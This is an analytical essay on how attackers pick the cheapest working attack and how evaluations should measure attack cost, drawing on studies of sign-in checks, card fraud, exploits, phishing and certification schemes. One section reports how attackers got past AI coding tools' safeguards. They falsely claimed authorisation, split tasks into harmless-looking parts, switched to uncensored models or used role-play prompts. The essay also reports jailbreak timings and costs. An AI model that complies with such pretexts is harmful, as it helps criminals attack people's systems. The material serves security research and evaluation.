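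- 50,867 by phishers, who trick people into giving up passwords, usually through fake sign-in pages.
- 453 by attackers who had chosen a particular victim, against 214 accounts in all.

The table shows the percentage of checks that the attacker failed to pass. A dash means that there were too few attempts to report.

| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last sign-in location | 100 | 10 | – |
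| Give the recovery phone number | 100 | 26 | 50 |
| Enter a code sent by SMS | 100 | 96 | 76 |
| Tap "Yes" on a phone prompt | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Use a security key | 100 | 100 | 100 (two attempts) |

A tester who used only bots would have rated all five checks as perfect. But asking for the last location was nearly useless against phishing, probably because the fake pages collected that information too.

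The results may overstate how well the checks stop bots, because some bots only test whether a password works and never try to go further, and the study counted these as blocked. The security-key results also rest on very few attempts, roughly 12 to 16 of each kind, judging by the margins of error of 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for phishing. Google's *New research* (2019) reports that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell for targeted phishing during its investigation. This supports the result, but people who buy a security key may be more careful in other ways.

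Targeted attackers also don't stop after one failure. Google found groups that charged about $750 to break into a single account and kept trying for more than a month. If each SMS check independently blocked 76% of attempts, the chance of blocking four in a row would be only

$$0.76^4\approx 0.33$$

For phone prompts, it would be about 0.66. Real attempts on one person aren't independent, since someone who has spotted one fake message may be more alert to the next. But a rate per attempt still overstates how safe a targeted person is.

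How a security key works is better evidence for it than these small samples. An SMS code works for whoever enters it, so a phishing page can ask for the code and immediately pass it to the real site. A phone prompt is somewhat safer because it shows the location and device type of the person signing in, but the user has to notice that something is wrong.

A security key is a small device that contains a secret number k. When the user signs in, the site sends a fresh random number r, and the browser adds the web domain w of the page that the user is on. The key then signs both:

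$$s=\text{Sign}_k(r,w)$$

On a fake page, w is the fake page's domain, so Google rejects the signature even if the attacker forwards it immediately. The user doesn't need to notice that the page is fake, and has no code to give away over the phone. Doerfler and colleagues attribute the protection to this domain check rather than to possession of a physical object.

### Removing what every attack needs

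The attackers in Google's study differed greatly in skill, but they all needed a proof of identity that would work from their own computers. Bots took it from old data breaches, phishers asked victims for it, and hired attackers asked repeatedly. A security key doesn't produce a proof that works anywhere else, so a more convincing fake page or message doesn't help the attacker.

Cash-machine thieves also all needed a card that the machine would accept and the matching PIN. Encryption stopped them from calculating the PIN, but they could still watch a customer type it, steal it from the post or get a dishonest clerk to issue it. The banks' fixes were also narrow. Leaving the account number off receipts stopped the Winchester method but didn't prevent theft from the post or fraud by clerks.

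The physical attacks on enclaves worked because the processor couldn't check whether data from memory was current, or because repeated data looked the same after encryption. The BadRAM update addressed neither weakness. An older version of SGX, made for personal computers, resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption every time it wrote to memory. Intel gave this up so that servers could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed to combine the stronger protection with that capacity.

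An attack that the designer hasn't considered may not share the common need. For example, someone who takes over a computer after its owner has signed in doesn't need to pass the sign-in check. An attacker may also look for a weaker way into the account. Phishers passed 8% of checks that sent a code to a backup e-mail address, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some had already broken into the backup account. For this reason, Google doesn't let a person who fails one check switch to a weaker class of check.

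Stronger checks also lock out legitimate users. In Google's experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone to hand when asked for it. Of the people who faced a check while signing in from an unfamiliar device and network, only 48% got in during the same session, although 97% did within a week. Some of those who failed were probably attackers. People who had chosen two-step sign-in were better prepared, and 88% got in during the same session, about the same as with a password alone. But even they passed only 67% of the checks that asked for a security key, mostly because they didn't have the key with them.

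Google therefore recommends security keys mainly to people at high risk, such as journalists and political campaign staff. It estimates that about one user in a million faces hired attackers. For most other people, a phone prompt blocks 99% of bulk phishing. A security key would add little protection against the attacks they are likely to face, and they could lose the key.

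## Which attacks do real attackers choose?

Evidence from card fraud, malware, phishing and the misuse of chatbots suggests that criminals usually choose the easiest method that works. We can learn much less from this evidence about how dangerous clever attacks are, because an attacker whose easy method still works has no reason to try anything else.

### Attackers and defenders taking turns

Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, model a defender who protects a valuable asset against several threats. Each threat has its own defence, available at a price the defender knows. The defender ranks the threats by their expected cost to an attacker, but the true costs vary randomly around these estimates. In each round, the defender chooses which defences to buy. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then carries out the cheapest attack still open, or does nothing if none would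 be profitable.

In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million, an attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The expected cost of using threat k is

$$c_k = \$15{,}000 + \$1{,}000\,(k-1)$$

If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the attacker breaks even on threat 11, at $25,000, and loses $1,000 on threat 12. A defender who knows the costs exactly should therefore build 11 defences and leave the other 14 threats open. This matches the first row of the table, in which no attacks occur.

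The table compares a defender who can build defences only once with one who can add more after seeing attacks. The return is the losses avoided minus the spending, as a percentage of the spending.

| Uncertainty about costs | Build once: defences | Build once: rounds with an attack (%) | Build once: return (%) | Add later: first defences | Add later: rounds with an attack (%) | Add later: return (%) |
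|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 11 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 31.2 | 9 | 6.1 | 52.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 100.0 | – | 7 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 100.0 | – | 3 | 32.7 | 18.9 |

At an uncertainty of 1, neighbouring threats can easily swap places in the ranking. A defender who can build only once buys a twelfth defence to be safe, while one who can add more later starts with nine, waits to see which routes attackers use, and closes those. The second defender is attacked more than twice as often but earns a return of 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for the first.

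At these percentages, building once costs about $18,600 per round and avoids $24,400 in losses, while adding defences later costs about $15,400 and avoids $23,500. Waiting therefore saves about $3,200 in spending and adds only about $900 in losses.

When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance builds no defences, because any defence would probably be in the wrong place, while a defender who can respond later still builds some.

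Waiting saves about $3,200 per round in this example, even though it raises the share of rounds with an attack by 3.7 percentage points, because each attack does limited damage. If attackers behaved the same way but each attack cost the defender more than about $90,000, the 12 defences would have been the better choice. Böhme and Moore leave out harm to anyone other than the defender. They also find that when uncertainty is moderate, large upfront costs make it worth building more defences at the start.

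In this model, defending against an expensive attack achieves nothing while a cheaper profitable one remains open. The model also implies that a record of past attacks can show which route was cheapest, but not how much more the next cheapest would have cost.

### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Böhme and Moore illustrate the model with UK payment cards. Banks replaced signatures with chip and PIN, in which the card carries a chip and the customer types a number. Fraud in shops fell, and so did losses from cards lost or stolen within the UK, as the banks had predicted.

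The criminals went on copying UK cards but took the money out at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Card-not-present fraud, which uses a card's details without the card itself, for example online, rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers card readers that check the PIN for online payments.

This is displacement, where attackers move to another method or target when a defender blocks one. Online shopping was also growing, so card-not-present fraud would probably have risen somewhat anyway. The cash withdrawals are clearer evidence of displacement, because criminals kept copying the same kind of card and changed only where they used the copies.

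Neither move required breaking the chip. In an illustration with invented costs, Böhme and Moore make technical attacks on PIN terminals more expensive than either foreign cash machines or card-not-present fraud. Closing one cheap route therefore sent criminals to other fairly cheap ones, much as the cash-machine thieves Ross Anderson described had ignored the encryption.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

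An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a weakness in software. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that attackers avoid developing new exploits while the old ones still earn enough, because developing an exploit has a large fixed cost and reusing it costs little. They cite earlier findings that attacks in practice used only about 100 of the 50,000 weaknesses listed in public databases.

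In their model, an exploit's income declines as people update their computers. Suppose a new exploit costs C to develop and opens up an extra share Δθ of N machines, each earning r per day. Owners fix machines at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. If the attacker adds the exploit at time T and never adds another, their equations give it a present value of

$$e^{-\delta T}\left(\frac{rN\,\Delta\theta}{\lambda+\delta}-C\right)$$

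A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no extra machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker loses C. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version. They also predict that these attackers will prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, which keeps C low, and will be slow to adopt new ones.

The third prediction doesn't follow from profit alone. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on T, so an attacker maximising profit would add the exploit immediately if the expression is positive and never if it is negative. Allodi and colleagues get a finite delay by adding a condition on marginal profit. The informal argument that people put off hard work while their current method brings in enough is more convincing.

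To test the predictions, Allodi and colleagues used records from more than a million computers running Symantec security software. The data, collected in 2013, contained about two million attack records, which matched 1,573 distinct signatures, or patterns that identify an attack. The researchers looked at pairs of attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second attack used the same weakness as the first.

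Repeat attacks on the same weakness were the most common kind for all four types of software. The model also predicts that attacks on a different weakness in the same version are rarer than attacks on a different version. This was true for browser plug-ins. Office software had no attacks of either kind to compare, and for servers the two were too close to tell which was rarer.

Contrary to the prediction, attackers exploited two weaknesses in the same version of Internet Explorer. But one exploit's code was essentially a rearranged copy of the other's, so the second took almost no extra work to develop. Without this pair, the results followed the predicted order. Allodi and colleagues found this explanation after seeing the data, but it fits their argument about fixed costs well.

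The evidence that attackers prefer easy weaknesses is less direct. When the second weakness was easy to exploit, attacks reached roughly 27% to 37% fewer machines, depending on the statistical method. The model predicts this because an easy exploit needs fewer victims to be worthwhile, but the difference could have other causes. The regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

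The evidence for slow change is stronger. Until about 800 days after the first attack, the next attack was more likely to use the same weakness than a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

Another possible explanation, besides laziness, is that a few skilled developers supply everyone else and lack the time to write more exploits. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they couldn't observe the developers directly.

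The model covers mass attackers, who want many victims and don't much care which. It doesn't cover specialist groups that study one valuable target and may develop a new exploit for it. These groups account for a small fraction of attacks, but a government department or a bank still can't ignore them. Some ordinary criminals also adapt quickly. According to Allodi and colleagues, attackers who target chip cards and need physical access have few methods but update them quickly.

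The Internet Explorer case suggests that, as AI makes attacks easier to find, mass attackers may have much less reason to stop at one exploit if a second takes almost no effort. Today's attackers may therefore be faster than the 2013 data suggest.

### Attackers who choose badly

The attacker in Böhme and Moore's model always knows the cheapest route, but real people make mistakes. *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) studied security games, in which the defender sets the odds of guarding each target and the attacker then chooses one to attack. Against human players, a defence computed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than one that allowed for human error.

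An invented example shows how this can happen. One guard protects two sites, one at a time. The attacker gains 4 from robbing the unguarded site and nothing from trying the guarded one. The defender loses 10 if site A is robbed, but only 2 if site B is.

If the guard is at A 51% of the time, the attacker expects to earn 1.96 there and 2.04 at B. A perfectly rational attacker always chooses B, and the defender loses an average of 1.02. But few people would notice such a small difference. If human attackers choose each site half the time, the average loss is

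$$\tfrac12(10\times0.49)+\tfrac12(2\times0.51)=2.96$$

Guarding A 80% of the time raises the loss against the perfect attacker to 1.60 but lowers the loss against human attackers to 1.80. The human attackers cause the larger loss here because the perfect attacker never robs the site whose loss would hurt the defender most.

### Attacks on machine learning in use

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined whether attackers use the optimised methods that researchers study. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then presented three case studies.

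The first case describes how Facebook stops spam. One layer of defence looks for automated activity, a second for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for unusual behaviour. Only the last layer uses classifiers to examine the content. A spammer who fools the image classifier may still fail because the account looks fake, and usually can't tell which layer stopped them. The first layer also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. This case explains why an attack on a model alone may not work, but it doesn't measure which attacks spammers tried.

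The second case study comes closer to doing so. A security company used several image classifiers to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to confuse the classifiers. The table shows the methods they identified. Some pages used more than one.

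| Method | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Repeating or overlaying forms or images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words for logging in | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

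Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop programs from reading text in images. None of the tricks requires a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove how phishers made any particular page.

A bigger problem is that the study looked only at pages that had left the system uncertain. An optimised attack that made the system confident a page was safe would not have reached the analysts, so the most successful attacks could be missing. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better.

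The third case study was a competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The teams could see each detector's score. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The number of queries was a poor guide to effort because it left out most of the work. The winning team of two used the fewest queries but relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. They finished on day 42, though that date overstates their effort because they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. A person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had apparently automated the work, so it may have spent little human time.

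Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out how often companies give outsiders the access that these attacks need. Outsiders could see the model and submit inputs, which would allow a white-box attack, in only 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but not see the model, which is the access a black-box attack requires.

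Limits on queries reduced the opportunities further. About 36% of respondents allowed no queries from outsiders and 16% allowed fewer than 100, while another 16% set no limit. Many published black-box attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries. About 29% of the systems allowed at least 100: 4.8% had a limit in that range, and the rest allowed more.

These figures describe access, not attacks that took place. They may understate the opportunities for attack, because 48.1% of respondents said they adapted models made by others. If the original model is public, an attacker can develop an attack on it and then try it on the company's version, which may need only one query.

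### What attackers ask of language models

For language models, some of the most direct evidence comes from attackers' own records. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed logs of the prompts that attackers had typed into AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which store these logs on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the logs online through their own security mistakes.

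Cisco Talos found that most of the time, the user just claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Many users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report weaknesses. Some split a task into parts that each looked harmless. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

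These claims are hard to judge because they are often true. Security professionals who test their clients' systems with permission ask for much the same help as criminals do. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that this puts the models in "a tough spot". A model would be useless to defenders if it refused every such request, but accepting every claim would let criminals get past its safeguards with one sentence.

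A refusal didn't always stop the attacker either. One person switched to an uncensored version of a model, which completed the task. In another case, the model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tools. Axios also reports that some attackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts, so checking who owns an account would not stop all of them.

The sample is biased towards people careless enough to expose their own logs, who may also be more likely to use crude methods. A skilled group that hides its work, or runs an open-weight model on its own machines, is much less likely to appear. The logs therefore show that simple claims can work, but we can't use them to estimate what share of attackers rely on such claims.

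Companies that run the models can see users who don't make this mistake. Google Cloud reports that government-backed attackers have misused Gemini for coding, researching targets and looking up known weaknesses. One technique was to tell the model to act as a cybersecurity expert, which also takes little effort. This suggests that the findings from the logs don't apply only to careless criminals, although a company can report only the misuse it detects.

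Cisco Talos found that unskilled users who got past the safeguards could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but had trouble improving or maintaining them. Experts achieved much more. A simple attack on a safeguard may therefore do more harm when the attacker is skilled enough to have carried out a sophisticated one.

### Should defenders prepare for optimised attacks?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most applications don't immediately need a model hardened against optimised attacks. Hardening makes training more expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it has to prevent enough damage to make up for the extra mistakes.

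Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and hardening lowers its accuracy by z. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the hardened one is wrong about attacks only as often as about other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, hardening then pays if

$$z<\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

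When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this simplifies to z < pA. In their example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so hardening should lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, noise training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 22 points, far above this limit.

But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same formula allows a loss of about 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. The formula shows what a company needs to estimate, but it doesn't support a general rule against hardening.

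They also argue that attackers usually have an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the written record instead. Malware authors can hide a program's contents with standard packing tools instead of optimising it against a detector. Companies can also make attacks harder without changing the model, for example by requiring users to register or by retraining regularly.

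*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders normally can't query these systems' models or see their gradients, and the most practical attacks are simple changes made without feedback. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in this setting relative to their drawbacks.

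The opposing view is that attackers use simple methods because these still work. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 discussion between Battista Biggio, a researcher in adversarial machine learning, and staff of the security company Sophos. Biggio suggested that testing combinations of realistic changes could reveal blind spots even in complex systems. Konstantin Berlin, Sophos's head of AI, asked why the company should prioritise such attacks when its detectors already missed many that were more common. Biggio replied that defences are meant to make attacks harder, and that this work helps.

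Berlin also argued that the optimisation itself takes little effort, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a common mark that defenders can recognise. This was a good argument in 2022, but it is probably weaker now, because software engineering is one of the main things the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs used AI for.

Attackers who don't use gradients may still be optimising their attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could use random search instead. Random search also broke several image defences that had stopped gradient attacks.

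The two sides disagree about whether p, the share of inputs that are attacks, can be treated as fixed, as it is in Raff and colleagues' calculation. In the weakest-link model, attackers do not use optimised attacks while something easier works, but may start once defenders close the easier routes. Raff and colleagues also expect optimised attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve only their standard security, and they recommend action now for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on.

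Past attacks alone aren't enough to predict when attackers will switch to optimised attacks. If optimised attacks cost slightly more than blurring a logo, phishers could switch to them within weeks of a fix. If they cost a thousand times more, phishers would probably try something else first, as card criminals did when they moved to foreign cash machines. A defender therefore needs to know what the next cheapest attack on its own system would cost, and that cost is falling as AI models do more of the skilled work.

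Whether the defender can respond in time also matters. Böhme and Moore's patient defender does well by adding a defence as soon as an attack reveals the need for it. A company that hosts its own model can often do this, but the developer of an open-weight model is like the defender who can build only once.

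## How should an evaluation cover cheap and costly attacks?

An evaluation can cover cheap and costly attacks by trying attacks at several costs, recording which cases each one breaks, and reporting how much of the system is open to an attacker with a given budget. Laboratories that certify smartcards and fingerprint readers already grade attacks by cost, and AI evaluators have begun to measure that cost in hours and dollars.

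### Scoring an attack on a smartcard

The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. A laboratory looks for attacks that work and scores the effort each one takes, which the standard calls attack potential. The easiest successful attack determines how well the product does.

The general method gives each attack a single score. For smartcards, ENISA adds the scores for identification (devising the attack) and exploitation (repeating it from a script). Each pair of numbers lists the identification score first.

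| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Inside knowledge | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
| Cards needed | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke kinds 7/8 |
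| Special test cards | 0, 2, 5 or 9, for identification only |

Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more. Special test cards speed up the work because they have some protection switched off or contain secrets that the laboratory already knows. A laboratory that uses them must also estimate the score for an attacker without them, and the lower score normally counts.

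A total below 16 receives no rating. Totals of 16 to 20 are rated basic, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high.

Suppose an expert spends three weeks learning to recover a card's secret key from tiny changes in its power use. The expert needs three cards, documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and a €50,000 oscilloscope. A trained technician can then follow the expert's script to repeat the attack on another card in six hours, using the same kind of oscilloscope.

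| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Inside knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Cards needed | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The sum is 22, so a card that needed a high rating would fail. If the price of a suitable oscilloscope fell below €10,000, the sum would drop to 18, which is only a basic rating. If all the cards shared one key, exploitation would add no points, and the remaining 13 points would be too low for any rating.

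Adding up points treats one resource as a substitute for another. An amateur with no equipment who needed more than a month and more than 100 cards in each phase would also score 22. A card issuer may be able to stop an attacker from collecting 100 cards but can't stop anyone from buying an oscilloscope, so it needs the separate scores as well as the total.

The value of an attack can also depend on how long it takes. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys stop working within days of the owner reporting it lost. An attack that took a week to extract those keys would be useless, but one that took a year might be worthwhile if the card held a key for the whole system.

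A laboratory rarely spends more than three months attacking a product, so it has to estimate the effort that longer attacks would take. ENISA allows such estimates only when measurements support them, and does not accept intuition or lucky successes as evidence.

Scores from different schemes aren't comparable. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers equipment such as payment terminals. It gives an expert 2 points for identification instead of 5, and adds points if the attacker needs long access to the device and might get caught. It also counts hours of labour, so unattended machine time counts for only a third. A total of 33 is high for a smartcard but moderate for a payment terminal.

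### What the smartcard points leave out

O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, argues that laboratories apply the smartcard method to products it doesn't suit. Phones and other connected devices face mostly remote attacks, for which the number of samples hardly matters. Manufacturers can often fix these devices with updates, and attackers often have to combine several weaknesses.

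The example is an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip that used four vulnerabilities in turn. O'Donoghue gives each one 6 to 8 points for identification. Each would score 8 or 9 under ENISA's table, because identifying it took one expert with standard equipment up to a week or a month.

A laboratory scores the whole attack at once, so expertise and equipment count only once. Even if finding all four vulnerabilities took more than a month, identification would add only 11 points. If anyone could then run the finished program within an hour on an ordinary computer, exploitation would add 2, for a total of 13, which earns no rating.

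That low total is a reasonable warning about reuse, but it doesn't reflect how difficult the attack was to devise. O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on these protected areas are rare. The attacker also had to control another program on the phone first. The points don't cover such conditions or how much harm the attack would do.

### Fake fingerprints and faces

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, certifies fingerprint readers, face recognition and similar systems. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts attempts to fool the sensor into three levels.

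| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Examples | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Standard | Printed fingerprint, photo of a face | 6 |
| B | Under a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Gelatine fingerprint, paper mask | 8 |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Detailed 3D-printed finger, silicone mask | 0 |

The levels also depend on how hard it is to get the victim's fingerprint, photo or other data. An attack takes the highest level that any one factor reaches. A layman's attack that took ten days would therefore count as Level C, and the laboratory wouldn't have to test it.

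For each type of attack, the laboratory makes fakes of 15 people's features and tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries. The two lower grades of certificate allow up to 15% of these tries to succeed, or 22 tries. The two higher grades allow up to 7%, or 10 tries. The system must pass against each type separately, so a good result against photos can't make up for a bad one against masks.

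Rules for checking a person's face against an identity document are stricter. At most 7% of attacks of each type may succeed, and fewer than 4% of all attacks, which the FIDO Alliance translates as at most 84 out of 2,100. A system that only just met the limit for each of the 14 types would fail overall, because 140 attacks would succeed.

The rules used to allow one exception at each level. A 2018 draft required attack success rates below 20% for five of six Level A types and three of four Level B types, but allowed a rate of nearly 50% for the remaining type at each level.

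Two other rules make the test harder to game. At least four of the Level B types must suit the technology under test, so the laboratory can't rely entirely on a standard set. The maker must also keep the same settings for all the tests, including those that measure how often the system rejects real users. Otherwise the maker could use strict settings when the system is tested with fakes and lenient ones when it is tested with real users.

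But the laboratory must give the maker its recipes for the fakes well in advance. This makes it easier for the maker to prepare for those fakes, so a pass is weaker evidence that the system can detect others. The test also leaves out injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video directly into the system. For face checks, the maker only has to document its protection against these attacks, and the laboratory only reviews the documents.

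Other schemes have started to fill these gaps. Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* describes harder tests as relatively new but useful against attacks that organisations already face. NIST's revised identity guidelines now require detection of injection attacks, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara has added this requirement to its certification criteria.

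### Measuring cost in hours and dollars

AI evaluators usually measure how long skilled testers take to get round a safeguard. AISI reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, but only for certain kinds of harmful request, and it found weaknesses in every system it tested. More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

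We can't conclude from the times of six and seven hours that safeguards got weaker, because they come from different systems and perhaps different kinds of request. Davies found that the kind of request can matter a great deal even for a single model. A tester also can't predict the time from how capable the model is. In Davies' data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

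One measured time is also a very rough estimate of the average. Suppose testers have the same small chance of success in every minute they work. If the average time is 7 hours, about one effort in ten will succeed within 45 minutes, and one in ten will take more than 16 hours. Under the same assumption, a single success after 7 hours gives a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 136 hours for the average.

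If each of AISI's two times came from a single effort, the interval for the ratio between them would run from about 2 to 800. The later system would very probably still be harder to break, but "forty times" would be only a rough estimate. Several testers working separately would give a much better one.

FAR.AI measured cost in dollars. Its testers collected public jailbreaks, added a few of their own, and combined them into about 1,500 attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* They chose some combinations at random, while an expert steered others towards techniques likely to work.

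*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This figure is the limit of their search, not the price of an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak was later found for GPT-5.6 Sol and produced help with cyberattacks.

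RAND, a US research organisation, grades defences by the attackers they can stop. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels for companies that want to prevent theft of a model's parameters:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs, such as one person with several days and up to $1,000.
- Level 2 should stop professionals who look for easy opportunities.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders.
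- Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

A state agency can also bribe a cleaner or guess a password, so a company that truly reached RAND's Level 5 would be safe from cheap attacks too. But testers may imagine the agency using only sophisticated methods, the same mistake the designers of cash machines made about their attackers. Nobody can run a billion-dollar test, so a claim to have reached Level 5, the highest level, has to rest largely on judgement. RAND's levels also concern theft, and a company could guard its model's parameters perfectly while its chatbot gave harmful answers to anyone who asked.

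### Combining results from several attack families

Suppose testers try 1,000 harmful requests on a chatbot. Rewording succeeds on 80 of them, role-play on 90 and optimised suffixes on 60. The mean success rate across the three attack families is 7.7%, and the highest is 9%, for role-play.

Neither figure gives the share of requests on which at least one family succeeds. If the 90 requests open to role-play include all the others, the share is 9%. If no request is open to more than one family, it is 23%. If success with one family has no bearing on success with another, it is

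$$1-(0.92\times0.91\times0.94)\approx 21.3\%$$

To find the true figure, the testers need a record of which attacks worked on each request. Let sᵢₖ be 1 if family k succeeds on case i and 0 if it fails. With n cases and K families,

$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}s_{ik}\;\le\;\max_k\frac1n\sum_i s_{ik}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_k s_{ik}$$

The three expressions are the mean success rate across attack families, the worst family's rate, and the share of inputs on which at least one family succeeds. The last equals 100% minus union robustness, and the testers can't calculate it from each family's total alone.

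The mean is the easiest of the three figures to manipulate. Adding seven families that never succeed would lower it from 7.7% to 2.3% without making the chatbot any safer. The other two figures would stay the same.

Records for each request can also show which fix would help most. Suppose rewording and role-play both work on 50 requests, rewording and suffixes on 30, and role-play and suffixes on 20, including 10 on which all three work. The total open to at least one family is then

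$$80+90+60-50-30-20+10=140$$

or 14%. Only 10 of these requests are open to rewording alone, compared with 30 for role-play alone and 20 for suffixes alone. Stopping suffixes would therefore close twice as many requests as stopping rewording, although rewording has the higher success rate.

But defending against rewording might still be worthwhile because rewording is so cheap for the attacker. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with rewording, $1 with role-play and $50 with a suffix. The table shows the share of requests open to an attacker who can spend up to each amount.

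| Budget per request | Before any fix | After stopping rewording |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 8% | 0% |
| $1 | 12% | 9% |
| $50 | 14% | 13% |

The fix stops attackers who can spend only 10 cents but makes little difference to those who can spend $50. A single overall rate would hide this, so an evaluation should report the share still open to attack at each budget. It should report that share both by the cost of discovering each attack and by the cost of reusing it.

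### How many tries does the attacker get?

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that succeeds on 0.5% of tries has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), and an even chance in just 139. Testers should therefore state how many tries they allowed and choose a number that real attackers could realistically make.

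The formula can be badly wrong if some targets are weaker than others. Suppose 0.5% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. The success rate per try is 0.5%, but repeating the same attack 500 times on each request breaks only 0.5% of them, not the 92% the formula predicts. A tester who tried each request once couldn't distinguish this case from one where every request has a 0.5% chance of breaking on each try.

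The FIDO test has a similar problem. Ten successes in 150 tries could mean that fakes of ten people each worked once, or that a fake of one person worked in all ten tries. Both results pass, but in the second case one person in 15 has almost no protection. The laboratory has to log every try, but it shares the log with the maker or the FIDO Alliance only if the Alliance asks for it.

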